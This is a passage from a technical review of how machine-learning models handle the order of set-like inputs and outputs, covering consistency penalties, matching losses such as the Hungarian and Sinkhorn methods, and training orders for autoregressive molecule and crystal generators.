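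2. From s, feed in two more elements, first as x₁, x₂ and then as x₂, x₁.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the two resulting states, (f(s, x₁, x₂) − f(s, x₂, x₁))².

A model that is invariant to swaps of neighbouring elements is invariant to every reordering, as explained earlier, so the penalty never has to sample full permutations. The penalty also requires order-independent results on shorter sequences made from the same elements, not just on complete sequences.

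Cohen-Karlik and colleagues compared SIRE with a penalty on randomly permuted sequences, using models trained to add ten small integers from only 200 examples. SIRE converged faster and reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the permuted-sequence penalty. But the results varied by about 10 points over five runs, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

They use recurrent networks because some invariant functions are easier to compute step by step. One example is parity, which is 1 if a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent network can compute parity by flipping a state whenever the next input is 1, and three hidden units are enough for lists of any length. The researchers prove that a Deep Sets model, which adds up the elements before processing the total, needs more units as the lists get longer. When both models were trained on lists of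 up to 10 elements and tested on lists of up to 100, the recurrent network learned parity and Deep Sets did not.

With SIRE, recurrent networks also did better than Deep Sets at adding longer lists of integers and at predicting their variance. The gap was small on the 3D shapes in ModelNet40. SIRE scored 83.5% against 82.5% for Deep Sets with 100 points per shape, and 87.8% against 87.2% with 1,000. With 5,000 points, the two were almost equal.

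An adjustable penalty can also help when order matters a little, whereas exact invariance would stop the model from using order at all. In the half-range task, the answer is the largest number in the first half of a list minus the smallest in the second half. For 7, 2, 9, 4 it is 7 − 4 = 3. Swapping 7 and 2 doesn't change the answer, but swapping 2 and 9 gives 9 − 2 = 7. SIRE penalises the model for responding to either swap, so the penalty's weight, λ, has to stay small. With λ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 93.5% to 95.8% for lists of 10 numbers and from 96.8% to 97.8% for lists of 20.

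SIRE produced a larger gain on handwritten digits whose pixels the researchers had shuffled within small neighbourhoods. A recurrent network that processed each image pixel by pixel classified 83.3% correctly without SIRE and 97.7% with it, compared with 96.3% for a convolutional network. Invariance may not explain the whole gain. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues noticed that SIRE also made the networks easier to train, perhaps because it works on shorter sequences. In long sequences, such as the 784 pixels of a digit, the training signal tends to fade as it travels back to the early inputs.

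### Consistency training for graphs written as text

*Small Language Models as Graph Classifiers* (2026) applies a consistency penalty to language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each graph becomes a text that lists every node with its neighbours, and the model predicts the graph's class as the next token. During training, a program renumbers the nodes at random to make several versions of each graph. The penalty measures how far each version's predicted probabilities are from the mean across versions, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two versions give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.10.

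The paper measures order dependence with the flip rate, the share of random renumberings for which the predicted class differs from the graph's most common prediction. The table shows results on four standard datasets of molecules and proteins.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Flip rate without penalty | Flip rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PROTEINS | 67.8% | 73.3% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
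| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MUTAG | 80.9% | 86.3% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BZR | 76.8% | 80.5% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PTC_MR | 54.7% | 55.9% | 13.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PROTEINS | 69.1% | 72.8% | 11.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MUTAG | 80.8% | 80.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, BZR | 74.0% | 81.0% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PTC_MR | 52.9% | 57.7% | 27.1% | 3.8% |

The penalty cut the flip rate by at least 70% in all eight cases. Accuracy rose in seven of them, but it typically varied by 4 to 10 points between the ten parts of each dataset used for testing, so the individual gains are uncertain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the models without it trained on a single version of each graph while the others trained on several, and random renumbering alone would have reduced disagreement. The paper also doesn't compare different values of λ.

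The researchers also tried giving each node's tokens an extra vector based on its number of neighbours, which doesn't depend on the numbering. The model could still use the order of the tokens, and adding the vector alone raised the flip rate in six of the eight cases. The researchers conclude that combining it with the penalty improves robustness on more complex datasets, but their figures give little support for this, since the combination had a higher flip rate than the penalty alone in seven of the eight cases.

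### Column order in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards for its answers. *TabXLLM* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to make predictions from tables. A program turns each row into sentences of the form "The [feature] is [value]", so every value keeps its column name and the sentences can appear in any order. For classification, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and anything else 0.

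Cai and colleagues build on an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This provides no training signal when all the answers are equally good or bad. They therefore write each row in four random column orders and sample five answers for each order. They score every answer against the other answers for the same order, with a weight of 0.1, and against all 20 answers together, with a weight of 0.9.

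Suppose all five of the model's answers are right for two of the column orders, and wrong but well formatted for the other two. The five rewards within each order are the same, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. Over all 20 answers, however, the mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. Training then makes the wrong answers less likely for the column orders that produced them. The method compares the answers' rewards, not the answers themselves, so it doesn't penalise disagreement directly.

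Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, always sampling 20 answers per row. Accuracy was 7.8 points below the full method with one random column order per row, as in plain random reordering. With four orders, it was 5.2 points below when they scored answers only within each order and 4.7 points below when they scored them only across all 20 answers. Most of the benefit thus came from comparing several orders of the same row in one update.

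The paper also argues that using more column orders makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct rises from 41% with five answers to 88% with 20. But the same calculation applies to 20 answers from a single column order, and sampling 20 answers without reordering improved accuracy by only 0.6 points over sampling five.

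On 50 datasets with training examples, the finished model reached 84.4% accuracy, about the same as TabPFN's 84.1%. On 53 new datasets without examples, it scored 70.2%, compared with 50.8% for the language model it started from. These figures reflect the whole training programme and don't measure how often the model's answers still change when the columns are reordered.

### The Transformer trained on OMol25

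A model can also come close to invariance without a penalty. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter Transformer to predict energies and forces from atomic coordinates, using 4 million structures from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large and varied dataset of quantum-chemical calculations. Their standard model has no positional encodings and, in its final stage of training, no causal mask, so it is permutation-equivariant by design.

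As an extreme test, they added positional encodings and compared the predicted energies for randomly reordered versions of the validation molecules. The predictions differed by less than 5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) on average, below 5% of the model's error relative to the quantum-chemical values. The standard model's average error was 118 meV. Because the variance identity adds squared errors, a spread this small would account for well under 1% of the total squared error, far less than the tenth that remained in Bjerrum's network.

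Kreiman and colleagues conclude that the model can learn permutation invariance from data, but how it did so is unclear. They mention random rotations of the molecules in both training stages but no shuffling of the atoms, so the result is not evidence that random reordering works. If OMol25 lists similar molecules in many different orders, the dataset could have had much the same effect as shuffling. If it follows a strict convention, the model generalised well beyond the orders it trained on. The classifier test described earlier could help distinguish these cases.

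The order was also of little use for the task, because the coordinates already show which atoms are close together and the model adds up one energy contribution per atom. By contrast, the autoencoder for PubChem molecules, which had to reproduce the stored order, failed on every molecule once its atoms were shuffled. The OMol25 figure is also an average for energies alone, so the changes could be larger for individual molecules or in the forces. Kreiman and colleagues don't recommend relying on learned invariance in practice, because invariance is easy to build into the architecture.

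## Comparing predictions with targets in any order

Random reordering and consistency penalties deal with the order of a model's input. When the output is also a set, such as the positions of the molecules in a crystal, the loss can depend on order too. As with the PubChem autoencoder from the first section, a loss that compares output i with target i penalises correct answers given in another order. A matching loss avoids this by pairing predictions with targets in whichever way gives the smallest total error before measuring the error.

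### How two right answers average to a wrong one

Suppose a model has to predict the positions of two identical particles, which are at 0 and 10. The dataset stores them as (0, 10) half the time and as (10, 0) the other half, and nothing in the input shows which order was used. The model outputs a and b, and a squared loss compares each output with the target at the same place in the list.

The expected loss for the first output is ½a² + ½(a − 10)², which is smallest at a = 5. The same holds for b. The model that minimizes this loss therefore predicts 5 twice, although there is never a particle at 5. Its expected loss is 25 + 25 = 50. The correct answer (0, 10) has a loss of 0 for one storage order and 200 for the other, so its expected loss is 100, twice as high. Making the model invariant to the order of its input doesn't help, because the ambiguity is in the order of the targets.

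The matching loss takes the better of the two pairings:

min{a² + (b − 10)², (a − 10)² + b²}.

Both (0, 10) and (10, 0) now score 0, while (5, 5) still scores 50.

If the dataset always stores the smaller position first, the index-based loss also reaches zero at (0, 10), and the model no longer learns to average the positions. But it then has to learn the storage convention as well as the positions, because (10, 0) is just as correct but has a loss of 200. The matching loss is the same for every stored order, so it doesn't reward learning the convention.

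The model also needs some way to produce different outputs. If an equivariant model receives identical inputs for both particles, as with the blank atoms in retrosynthesis, it must give both the same output, so (5, 5) is the best it can do even with a matching loss. Designers therefore start each output from a different random position or give it its own learned vector.

Giving each output a fixed place also causes what *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (2019) calls the responsibility problem. When two particles trade places by circling each other, the outputs must jump at some point, for the same reason that a canonical order must. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a model that avoids this by starting from a guessed set and adjusting it by gradient descent until an invariant encoder maps it to the desired vector. Each adjustment is permutation-equivariant,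 so no output is permanently responsible for a particular element.

### Finding the best pairing

Two elements can be paired in 2 ways, but 17 elements can be paired in 17!, or about 3.6 × 10^14. Let C_ij be the cost of pairing prediction i with target j, for example their squared distance. The assignment problem is to

minimise Σ C_ij P_ij,

where every P_ij is 0 or 1 and each row and column of P sums to 1. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, solves it exactly in a number of steps that grows roughly with n³ instead of n!.

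The algorithm uses the fact that subtracting a constant from a whole row or column of costs lowers the total of every pairing equally, so the best pairing stays the same. Suppose the predictions are 5 and 9, the targets are 6 and 3, and the cost is the distance:

1. The rows of the cost matrix are (1, 2) and (3, 6). Taking the closest pair first would match 5 with 6, leaving 9 for 3, at a total cost of 1 + 6 = 7.
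2. Subtract the smallest entry of each row. The rows become (0, 1) and (0, 3).
3. Subtract the smallest entry of each column. The rows become (0, 0) and (0, 2).
4. Choose zeros so that each row and column has one. This pairs 5 with 3 and 9 with 6, at an original cost of 2 + 3 = 5.

Larger problems may need further rounds of subtraction before a complete set of zeros appears.

A simpler option is the Chamfer loss, which compares every prediction with its nearest target and every target with its nearest prediction. It needs only about n² comparisons, but *Deep Set Prediction Networks* points out that it gives a loss of zero for the sets {a, a, b} and {a, b, b}. A model could therefore put two molecules in one place and one in the other, when it should do the reverse, without any penalty. An assignment would penalize this error because it uses every target exactly once.

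The pairing should follow the same restrictions as any other permutation. An infinite penalty rules out a pair, and *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) uses this to avoid matching atoms of different elements when scoring predictions. Bonds are harder because whether a bond is correct depends on how both of its atoms are matched. The total penalty is then no longer a sum over separate pairs, so the Hungarian algorithm alone can't minimise it.

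### From speech to object detection

Matching losses became popular in speech separation, where a network receives a recording of several people talking at once and outputs one track per speaker. The tracks have no natural order. In *Permutation Invariant Training of Deep Models for Speaker-Independent Multi-talker Speech Separation*, Yu, Kolbæk and colleagues (2016) computed the error for all S! ways of assigning S speakers to the outputs and trained on the smallest. Validation error fell quickly during training with this method, but hardly fell with a fixed assignment.

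Because any assignment was allowed and the network worked on short segments, it could switch speakers between segments. With segments of five frames, one network improved the signal-to-distortion ratio for new speakers by 10.4 decibels when the researchers put the tracks in the right order in every segment, but worsened it by 0.8 decibels when they assumed that the order never changed.

Trying all 10! assignments is impractical for ten speakers. *Towards Listening to 10 People Simultaneously* (2020) instead used Sinkhorn's algorithm, explained below, and *Many-Speakers Single Channel Speech Separation with Optimal Permutation Training* (2021) used the Hungarian algorithm.

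In object detection, the DETR model used Hungarian matching to pair predicted objects with the real ones in an image. *DN-DETR* (2022) points out that a small change in the matching costs can change the whole pairing, so the same output may be trained to predict different objects at different times. This instability explains only part of DETR's slow training. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) removed it by using fixed pairings from an already trained DETR, which helped only in the first few epochs. *Explore Intrinsic Geometry for Query-based Tiny and Oriented Object Detector* (2026) still treats pairings that change between a detector's processing stages as a critical bottleneck.

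### Softening the match

In the example with particles at 0 and 10, suppose the current outputs are 4.9 and 5.1. Exact matching pulls the first output towards 0. If a noisy update changes the outputs to 5.1 and 4.9, the pairing flips and the first output is pulled towards 10 instead.

The Sinkhorn relaxation replaces the yes-or-no pairing with weights between 0 and 1. It minimises

Σ C_ij P_ij + ε Σ P_ij log P_ij,

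where the rows and columns of P still sum to 1. The second sum is the negative of the entropy of P. It is smallest when the weights are spread evenly, and ε sets how strongly it counts. To find P, Sinkhorn's algorithm starts from exp(−C_ij/ε), rescales the rows to sum to 1, then the columns, and repeats until both conditions hold.

With squared distances and ε = 10, outputs of 4.9 and 5.1 give the first output a weight of 0.55 on the target 0 and 0.45 on the target 10. The loss pulls it towards their weighted average, 4.5. If the two outputs swap values, that average moves only to 5.5, whereas exact matching would switch the first output's target from 0 to 10. When the outputs have separated to 4 and 6, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the matching sharpens as the predictions improve. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) shows the same sharpening in DETR, where regularised matches ended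 up one-to-one. Exact matches jumped between predictions from one epoch to the next early in training.

Too much softening brings the averaging back. In this example, the loss is smallest for outputs of 5 − d and 5 + d, where d = 5 tanh(10d/ε). The outputs are almost exactly 0 and 10 for ε = 10, and about 1.4 and 8.6 for ε = 40. When ε is 50 or more, the only solution is d = 0, so the best prediction is again 5 for both outputs.

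### SinkFast and packing identical molecules

Jehanno, Menegaux and colleagues (2025) applied soft matching to crystals in *Challenges in Non-Polymeric Crystal Structure Prediction*. Their benchmark, COD-Cluster17, contains about 111,000 assemblies of 17 identical molecules from the Crystallography Open Database. Each assembly is a central molecule and its 16 nearest neighbours in a real crystal. The dataset's creators randomly shifted and rotated every molecule, and the model has to move the molecules back into a crystal packing without changing their shape.

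In the original task, molecule i had to return to position i, but this numbering is arbitrary because the molecules are identical. To make SinkFast, Jehanno and colleagues kept the network of an earlier method, AssembleFlow, but trained it to predict all the final positions in one step with a soft matching loss. This loss can measure the error between a pair of molecules in different ways. The standard measure adds the squared error in position to a weighted squared error in rotation. Another uses the mean squared displacement of the atoms, which removes the need to tune that weight.

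Jehanno and colleagues also changed the evaluation. The usual score, packing matching, compares the distance between each pair of molecules in the prediction with the corresponding distance in the real assembly. Shifting or rotating the whole assembly doesn't affect the score, but renumbering the molecules does, so they computed it after finding the best assignment of predicted molecules to real ones. On a subset of 5,000 assemblies, this change alone reduced AssembleFlow's error for the molecules' centres from 6.28 to 3.86 Å, which means more than a third of the apparent error came from the numbering.

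The table gives matched errors for both methods with the standard cost, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Centres, AssembleFlow | Centres, SinkFast | Atoms, AssembleFlow | Atoms, SinkFast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COD-Cluster17, 5,000 assemblies | 3.86 Å | 3.60 Å | 5.79 Å | 5.54 Å |
| COD-Cluster17, all | 3.51 Å | 3.47 Å | 5.60 Å | 5.51 Å |
| OMC25-Cluster17 | 3.56 Å | 3.59 Å | 4.92 Å | 5.00 Å |

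SinkFast's lead for centres is about 7% on the small subset. On the full dataset, it shrinks to 1%, which is within the variation between runs, or to 3% with the displacement cost. SinkFast has no clear gain in either score on OMC25-Cluster17, which Jehanno and colleagues built from about 43,000 simulated crystals.

SinkFast doesn't have the lowest error for centres on the small subset, either. Cond-CDVAE, a model pretrained on inorganic crystals, reached 2.19 Å. But it places atoms individually and produces molecules that differ chemically from the targets, so we can learn little from the comparison about packing a given molecule.

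### What the matching loss contributes

The small lead over AssembleFlow understates the effect of matching, because AssembleFlow reduces the same problem with another technique. It trains with flow matching, in which the network learns to move molecules gradually from random starting positions to their final ones. An ablation on the full COD-Cluster17 dataset, using the displacement cost, separates the effects of the two techniques.

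| Training | Centres | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 12.98 Å | 10.44 Å |
| Flow matching only | 3.51 Å | 5.60 Å |
| Matching loss only | 3.41 Å | 5.54 Å |
| Both | 3.29 Å | 5.53 Å |

For one-step prediction, the matching loss cuts the error for centres by a factor of 3.8. Without it, the error is about what averaging would produce. Averaging would put all 17 molecules in one spot, so the error would equal the typical distance between two molecules in the real cluster, roughly estimated at 13 Å for medium-sized organic molecules. On the 5,000-assembly subset, the error without matching was only 5.57 Å. Perhaps the network memorised the arbitrary numbering of so few examples, and so still learned to spread the molecules out.

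Flow matching with an index-based loss achieves most of the same improvement. In the example with two particles, a particle that has already moved to 2 is probably on its way to 0, so the network no longer has to predict the average. Jehanno and colleagues conclude that the two techniques are largely redundant. Using both gave the best spacing between centres but a larger overall displacement error (9.51 Å) than the matching loss alone (8.70 Å).

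The matching loss takes much less computation. It raised training time per epoch by 20%, from 53.6 to 64.1 seconds, and does not slow prediction. AssembleFlow took 2,678.5 seconds per epoch with 50 time steps, but flow matching usually trains on one random step per example, so Jehanno and colleagues consider the number of epochs a fairer comparison. SinkFast needed fewer than 100 epochs, while AssembleFlow needed 350, about 3.5 times as many. SinkFast also predicted faster, taking 0.02 seconds per batch to AssembleFlow's 0.89.

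The case for soft over exact matching is weaker. Jehanno and colleagues chose Sinkhorn because exact matching had made training unstable in preliminary experiments, but the final scores barely differ. With the standard cost, the error for centres on the small subset was 3.60 Å with soft matching and 3.64 Å with exact matching. On the full dataset, it was 3.47 Å with soft matching and 3.37 Å with exact matching. Exact matching can train a network because the error has an ordinary gradient once the pairs are fixed.

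Soft matching also requires tuning ε, which controls the amount of softening. On the small subset, the error was 3.64 Å with ε = 10 and 6.58 Å with ε = 100, as expected if too much softening restores the averaging. The error was also higher, at 4.50 Å, with ε = 0.001. Such a small value should nearly reproduce exact matching, which did better, so the algorithm probably hadn't converged.

### Ambiguities that matching leaves in place

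SinkFast positions molecules better than it orients them. On the small subset, leaving every molecule as it started gives a position error of 11.55 Å and a rotation error (the displacement of atoms caused by wrong orientations) of 5.42 Å. With the standard cost, SinkFast reduced the position error to 6.63 Å but raised the rotation error to 5.87 Å. AssembleFlow also raised the rotation error, to 5.65 Å. Jehanno and colleagues acknowledge that the orientations are highly incorrect, and an attempt to fix them with a rotation-equivariant network failed.

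Matching removes only the ambiguity in the numbering. The same molecule can crystallise in several arrangements, and COD-Cluster17 doesn't specify which one the model should predict. It also leaves out the crystal's repeating grid, so a molecule placed correctly in a neighbouring cell counts as wrong. A model that predicts a single answer may still average over these possibilities.

Other work confirms that these methods are far from practical use. In *OXtal*, Jin, Nica and colleagues (2025) tested generators on 50 crystals of rigid molecules, with 30 attempts each. They counted a crystal as approximately solved if an attempt had no colliding molecules and at least 8 of 15 molecules matched the real packing to within 2 Å. A pretrained AssembleFlow solved none, while their own diffusion model solved 30%.

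Newer generators use matching differently or not at all. Clari, the model in *Fast Organic Crystal Structure Prediction with Unit Cell Flow Matching*, solved 77% of the same crystals. Before each training step, it uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair molecules in the random starting state with molecules of the same kind in the target. This reorders whole molecules, so their bonds stay intact, and it makes the paths from start to target straighter. The paper's ablations cover other design choices, so it is unclear how much the pairing contributes. *Packora* (Kim, Seong and Ahn, 2026) trains a flow-based generator with a loss that compares atoms by index. The generator equalled or beat Clari and OXtal on all six of their benchmarks, so a generator that builds its output gradually can do well without a matching loss.

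## Generating structures that have no natural order

An autoregressive model builds a molecule one atom at a time, so it needs an order for the atoms, which the molecule itself doesn't have. The matching losses in the previous section compare finished sets, so they don't provide one. A designer can train the model on the stored order, shuffle the atoms, or change what the model predicts at each step. Shuffling helps many models that take molecules as input, but it has made several models that generate them much worse.

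### The likelihood of a set

For a list x of n atoms, an autoregressive model multiplies the probabilities of its steps:

q(x) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}).

Every order of the atoms gives the same molecule S. If no two atoms are identical in both element and position, the probability of generating S is therefore a sum over all n! permutations P:

p(S) = Σ q(Px).

Training should maximise log p(S), but the sum has too many terms to compute for all but the smallest molecules. Jensen's inequality offers a way round this, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

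log p(S) = log n! + log[(1/n!) Σ q(Px)] ≥ log n! + (1/n!) Σ log q(Px).

A program can estimate the last term by drawing one random order and computing log q(Px). Since log n! doesn't depend on the model, training on random orders maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

If a model generates the two heavy atoms of methanol as CO with probability 0.4 and as OC with probability 0.1, the true likelihood is 0.5, while the bound corresponds to 2 × √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The two are equal only if the model gives both orders the same probability. A model that generates CO with probability 0.5 and never generates OC produces methanol just as often, but its bound is minus infinity.

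Training on one stored order also maximises a lower bound, because q(CO) is one term of the sum. The bound is exact if the model never uses another order. A perfect model would reach the same likelihood with either method, so the choice matters only because some predictions are harder than others for real models.

### What full shuffling costs

In *Generative Language Model for Catalyst Discovery*, Mok and Back (2024) ran an early test of shuffling. They trained a language model called CatGPT on two million catalyst structures written as text. Each text gives the dimensions of the repeating cell, then the element and coordinates of every atom. The solid's interior atoms come first, then its surface atoms, and then the adsorbate, the molecule attached to the surface.

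When the researchers shuffled the order of the atoms across the whole dataset, the training curves got clearly worse. Moving or rotating the structures barely affected the curves, but the researchers did this to only two-thirds of the data. A higher loss alone would prove little, because even a perfect model can't predict which atom comes next in a random order. For n distinct atoms, this uncertainty adds log n! to the loss.

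But the generated structures got worse too, and Mok and Back traced this to the loss of a signal for when to stop. In the original order, adsorbate atoms came near the end of the text, so their appearance raised the model's probability of stopping. After shuffling, this probability rose only gradually with the length of the text, and the model kept placing atoms in the same position.

In *Autoregressive Latent Diffusion for 3D Molecule Generation*, Ottomano, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how atom order affects molecule generation, using a model called KRONOS. An autoencoder turns each atom into a vector that describes its element, bonds and position. A causal Transformer processes the vectors generated so far, and a small diffusion model uses the Transformer's output to generate the next vector. The autoencoder is permutation-equivariant, so the effect of order must come from the Transformer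 and diffusion model. The table shows the results on QM9.

| Order of the atoms in training | Valid molecules | Stable atoms | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored order | 98.0% | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| Stored order in half of the examples, some fragments moved to the front in the other half | 97.3% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| Random order | 74.2% | 88.4% | 35.2% |

An atom is stable if it has the right number of bonds, and a molecule is stable only if all its atoms are. An 11-point drop in atom stability therefore becomes a 60-point drop in molecule stability.

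The mixed training in the middle row varies the order only slightly. Ottomano and colleagues cut each molecule into chemically meaningful fragments and move a random selection of them to the front. The order within the selection and within the remainder is fixed, and hydrogens bonded to carbon always come last. A molecule with K fragments has 2^K − 2 possible selections. The median QM9 molecule has two fragments, so it appears in training in at most three orders, including the stored one. By comparison, ethanol's nine atoms can be ordered in 362,880 ways. The result shows that a little variation does little harm, but it doesn't show how much variation a model can tolerate.

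*Scalable Autoregressive 3D Molecule Generation* (Cheng, Sun and Aspuru-Guzik, 2025) presents Quetzal, a similar generator that works directly with elements and coordinates. Quetzal uses the order of atoms in the data files. Cheng and colleagues think this order probably comes from SMILES strings or hand-drawn structures, and they consider it important that the order keeps nearby atoms together. Rose, Jacob and colleagues (2025) report in *NEAT* that training on random orders made Quetzal substantially worse too.

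### Why random orders make prediction harder

Suppose a model has placed one of ethanol's carbon atoms. If the list follows the bonds, the next atom is one bond length away. If the order is random, the next atom could be any of the other eight, including a hydrogen at the far end of the molecule. That hydrogen's position depends on the atoms in between, which the model hasn't placed yet.

Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026), in *OrderGPT*, prove that such gaps can cause a lasting loss of accuracy. Take three variables in a chain, where the second depends on the first and the third on the second. A model that follows the chain needs only the links between neighbours. In a third of all orders, however, it must predict one end from the other without knowing the middle:

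p(y₃ | y₁) = Σ p(y₂ | y₁) p(y₃ | y₂), summed over all values of y₂.

Yang and colleagues construct chains for which this sum is harder to represent than the individual links. If each variable has four possible values, a model that follows the chain in either direction needs only two features (numbers that it passes to its output layer), but a model that skips the middle variable needs at least three. A model with two features therefore has a higher loss under random orders than when it follows the chain, even with unlimited data and perfect training. The theorem shows that longer training can't always remove this gap, though it doesn't show that molecules behave like these chains.

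### PRISMat: predicting all the remaining atoms

Random orders also make the training labels noisy, because the "correct" next atom changes with every shuffle. Schlesinger, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMat*, remove this noise in a generator for crystals. A statistical model first draws the shape of the unit cell. A graph network then adds the elements one by one, and a flow-matching network finally positions all the atoms together. Only the graph network is autoregressive, and its training step works like this:

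1. Give the network the cell and some of a real crystal's atoms, without their positions.
2. Work out the share of each element among the missing atoms. If none are missing, the target is a stop token with probability 1.
3. Penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction and this target.

For a crystal with two nickel and two titanium atoms, the first target is half nickel and half titanium. After one nickel atom is placed, the target is one-third nickel and two-thirds titanium. The order of the given atoms doesn't affect the network's output, and the order of the missing atoms doesn't affect the target, so each training update is permutation invariant.

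Schlesinger and colleagues compared PRISMat with the same network trained on randomly shuffled atoms. Of the crystals PRISMat generated, 1.36% were metastable (close enough to stable that they might exist), different from one another and absent from the training data, compared with 1.00% with shuffling. PRISMat produced more valid crystals (83.7% against 82.2%) but slightly fewer metastable ones (14.9% against 15.0%). The percentages the paper reports are all multiples of 0.04, which fits a sample of 2,500 crystals. The main result would then be 34 crystals against 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

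A small difference is expected, because in a random order every missing atom is equally likely to come next, so the single-atom labels average out to PRISMat's target. If both versions use the usual cross-entropy loss, they have the same expected gradient, and PRISMat's version only has less noise.

Shuffling reduced validity far less for PRISMat than for KRONOS, which lost 24 points, although the two tests define validity differently. PRISMat's network ignores the order of its input anyway, and it chooses only the elements, while the next stage determines the positions.

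Among complete systems, SGEquiDiff, which adds elements in a predefined order, still did better than PRISMat. Of SGEquiDiff's crystals, 3.40% were metastable, unique and new, compared with 1.92% of PRISMat's after a filter removed crystals with unbalanced charges. SGEquiDiff also uses information about crystal symmetry, so the order may not explain its lead. PRISMat was faster, taking 11.5 seconds of computation per successful crystal, compared with 19.3 for SGEquiDiff.

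### NEAT: growing a molecule along its bonds

A stored order is hardest to justify when the user supplies part of the molecule. In drug discovery, chemists often keep a ring system, called the scaffold, and vary the groups attached to it. Quetzal works as intended only if the scaffold's atoms come first in the finished molecule's file order, but nobody knows that order before the molecule exists.

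Rose and colleagues designed NEAT to complete any scaffold. Its training step is as follows:

1. Pick a random atom in a training molecule and grow a connected piece around it, adding a random selection of neighbouring atoms in each round.
2. Find all the atoms that are bonded to the piece but not yet in it.
3. Train a Transformer, without positional encodings or a causal mask, to predict the share of each element among these atoms.
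4. Train a flow-matching network to predict the position of each of these atoms, given its element.

Suppose the piece is ethanol's middle carbon. Its neighbours are a carbon, an oxygen and two hydrogens, so NEAT's target is 1/4 carbon, 1/4 oxygen and 1/2 hydrogen. PRISMat's rule would use all eight remaining atoms, giving 1/8 carbon, 1/8 oxygen and 3/4 hydrogen. NEAT's target excludes the hydrogens at the far ends, which the model couldn't yet place reliably.

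Rose and colleagues tested NEAT and Quetzal on 100 ring scaffolds from GEOM-Drugs, a dataset of drug-like molecules, with 1,000 completions of each scaffold. NEAT's completions were valid in 92.7% of cases and Quetzal's in 28.1%. When the models generated whole molecules without a scaffold, 93.9% of NEAT's and 90.1% of Quetzal's were valid, so the models differ mainly in how well they continue from a given part.

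Ottomano and colleagues later compared the two with KRONOS. For the last column, each model completed fragments of GEOM-Drugs molecules, using about 15,000 molecule-fragment pairs.

| Model | Order of the atoms in training | Valid molecules, QM9 | Stable molecules, QM9 | Valid completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quetzal | Stored order | 94.8% | 87.4% | 48.7% |
| KRONOS | Stored order, or some fragments first | 97.3% | 92.6% | 79.7% |
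| NEAT | None | 93.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

NEAT was the best at completing fragments and the worst at generating small molecules from scratch. KRONOS closes 31 points of the 45-point gap between Quetzal and NEAT on fragments, although it still generates atoms in sequence. Some of this improvement may come from its autoencoder, since KRONOS differs from Quetzal in more than its training orders.

NEAT also needs bond information for its training data. Rose and colleagues warn that this may limit its use for inorganic crystals and metal-organic compounds, where it can be unclear which atoms are bonded.

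### Atomic Design Transformer: random growth orders

*Atomic Design Transformer* (Kotani, 2026) keeps an ordinary causal Transformer and varies the order in which molecules grow. In every epoch, a program picks three starting atoms at random from each molecule, then repeatedly adds a random atom bonded to one already chosen. The model learns to predict each new atom as a short group of tokens giving its element, the earlier atom it is attached to, and its distance and direction from that atom. The direction is measured relative to earlier bonds, so rotating the molecule doesn't change the tokens.

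The model has no positional encodings, but its causal mask can still reveal the order, and its tokens specify an earlier atom by how many places back it is in the list. Any insensitivity to order must therefore come from training on random growth orders.

On QM9, 87.5% of the 10,000 molecules generated by Kotani's Atomic Design Transformer were stable. Cheng and colleagues report 90.4% for Quetzal, while the fully shuffled KRONOS reached only 35.2%. Kotani's task was easier than that of KRONOS, however, because the Atomic Design Transformer generates only heavy atoms and leaves the hydrogens to other software. It also starts each molecule from three atoms taken from a training example, and QM9 molecules have at most nine heavy atoms.

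For drug-like molecules, Kotani gave the model seven ring scaffolds and generated 10,000 completions of each. A completion counted as a success if the molecule was stable and kept its bonds when a quantum-chemical program relaxed its geometry. The success rate was 29.7% for benzene, 11.1% for pyrazine and 17.7% on average. The average fell to 9.6% for a version trained on molecules with up to 50 heavy atoms instead of 30. This test is much stricter than the validity checks for NEAT, so the scores aren't comparable. The scores also don't isolate the benefit of random growth orders, because the models in the QM9 comparison differ in many other ways.

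### OrderGPT: learning a single order

OrderGPT looks for one good order and then uses it for every example. This requires elements with a fixed identity, such as the columns of a table or the joints of a body. Atoms don't qualify, because atom 5 in one molecule has nothing to do with atom 5 in another. Yang and colleagues train the model as follows:

1. Train a causal Transformer to predict the variables in random orders, telling it which variable comes next.
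2. Record A_ij, the average attention that the model gives to variable j when it predicts variable i.
3. Combine the two directions into W_ij = √(A_ij A_ji), which is large only if both variables attend to each other.
4. Give each variable a coordinate z_i on a line so that ½ Σ W_ij (z_i − z_j)² is as small as possible. The coordinates must average zero and have a fixed overall length, which stops them from all being equal.
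5. Sort the variables by coordinate, and choose the direction in which later variables attend more to earlier ones.
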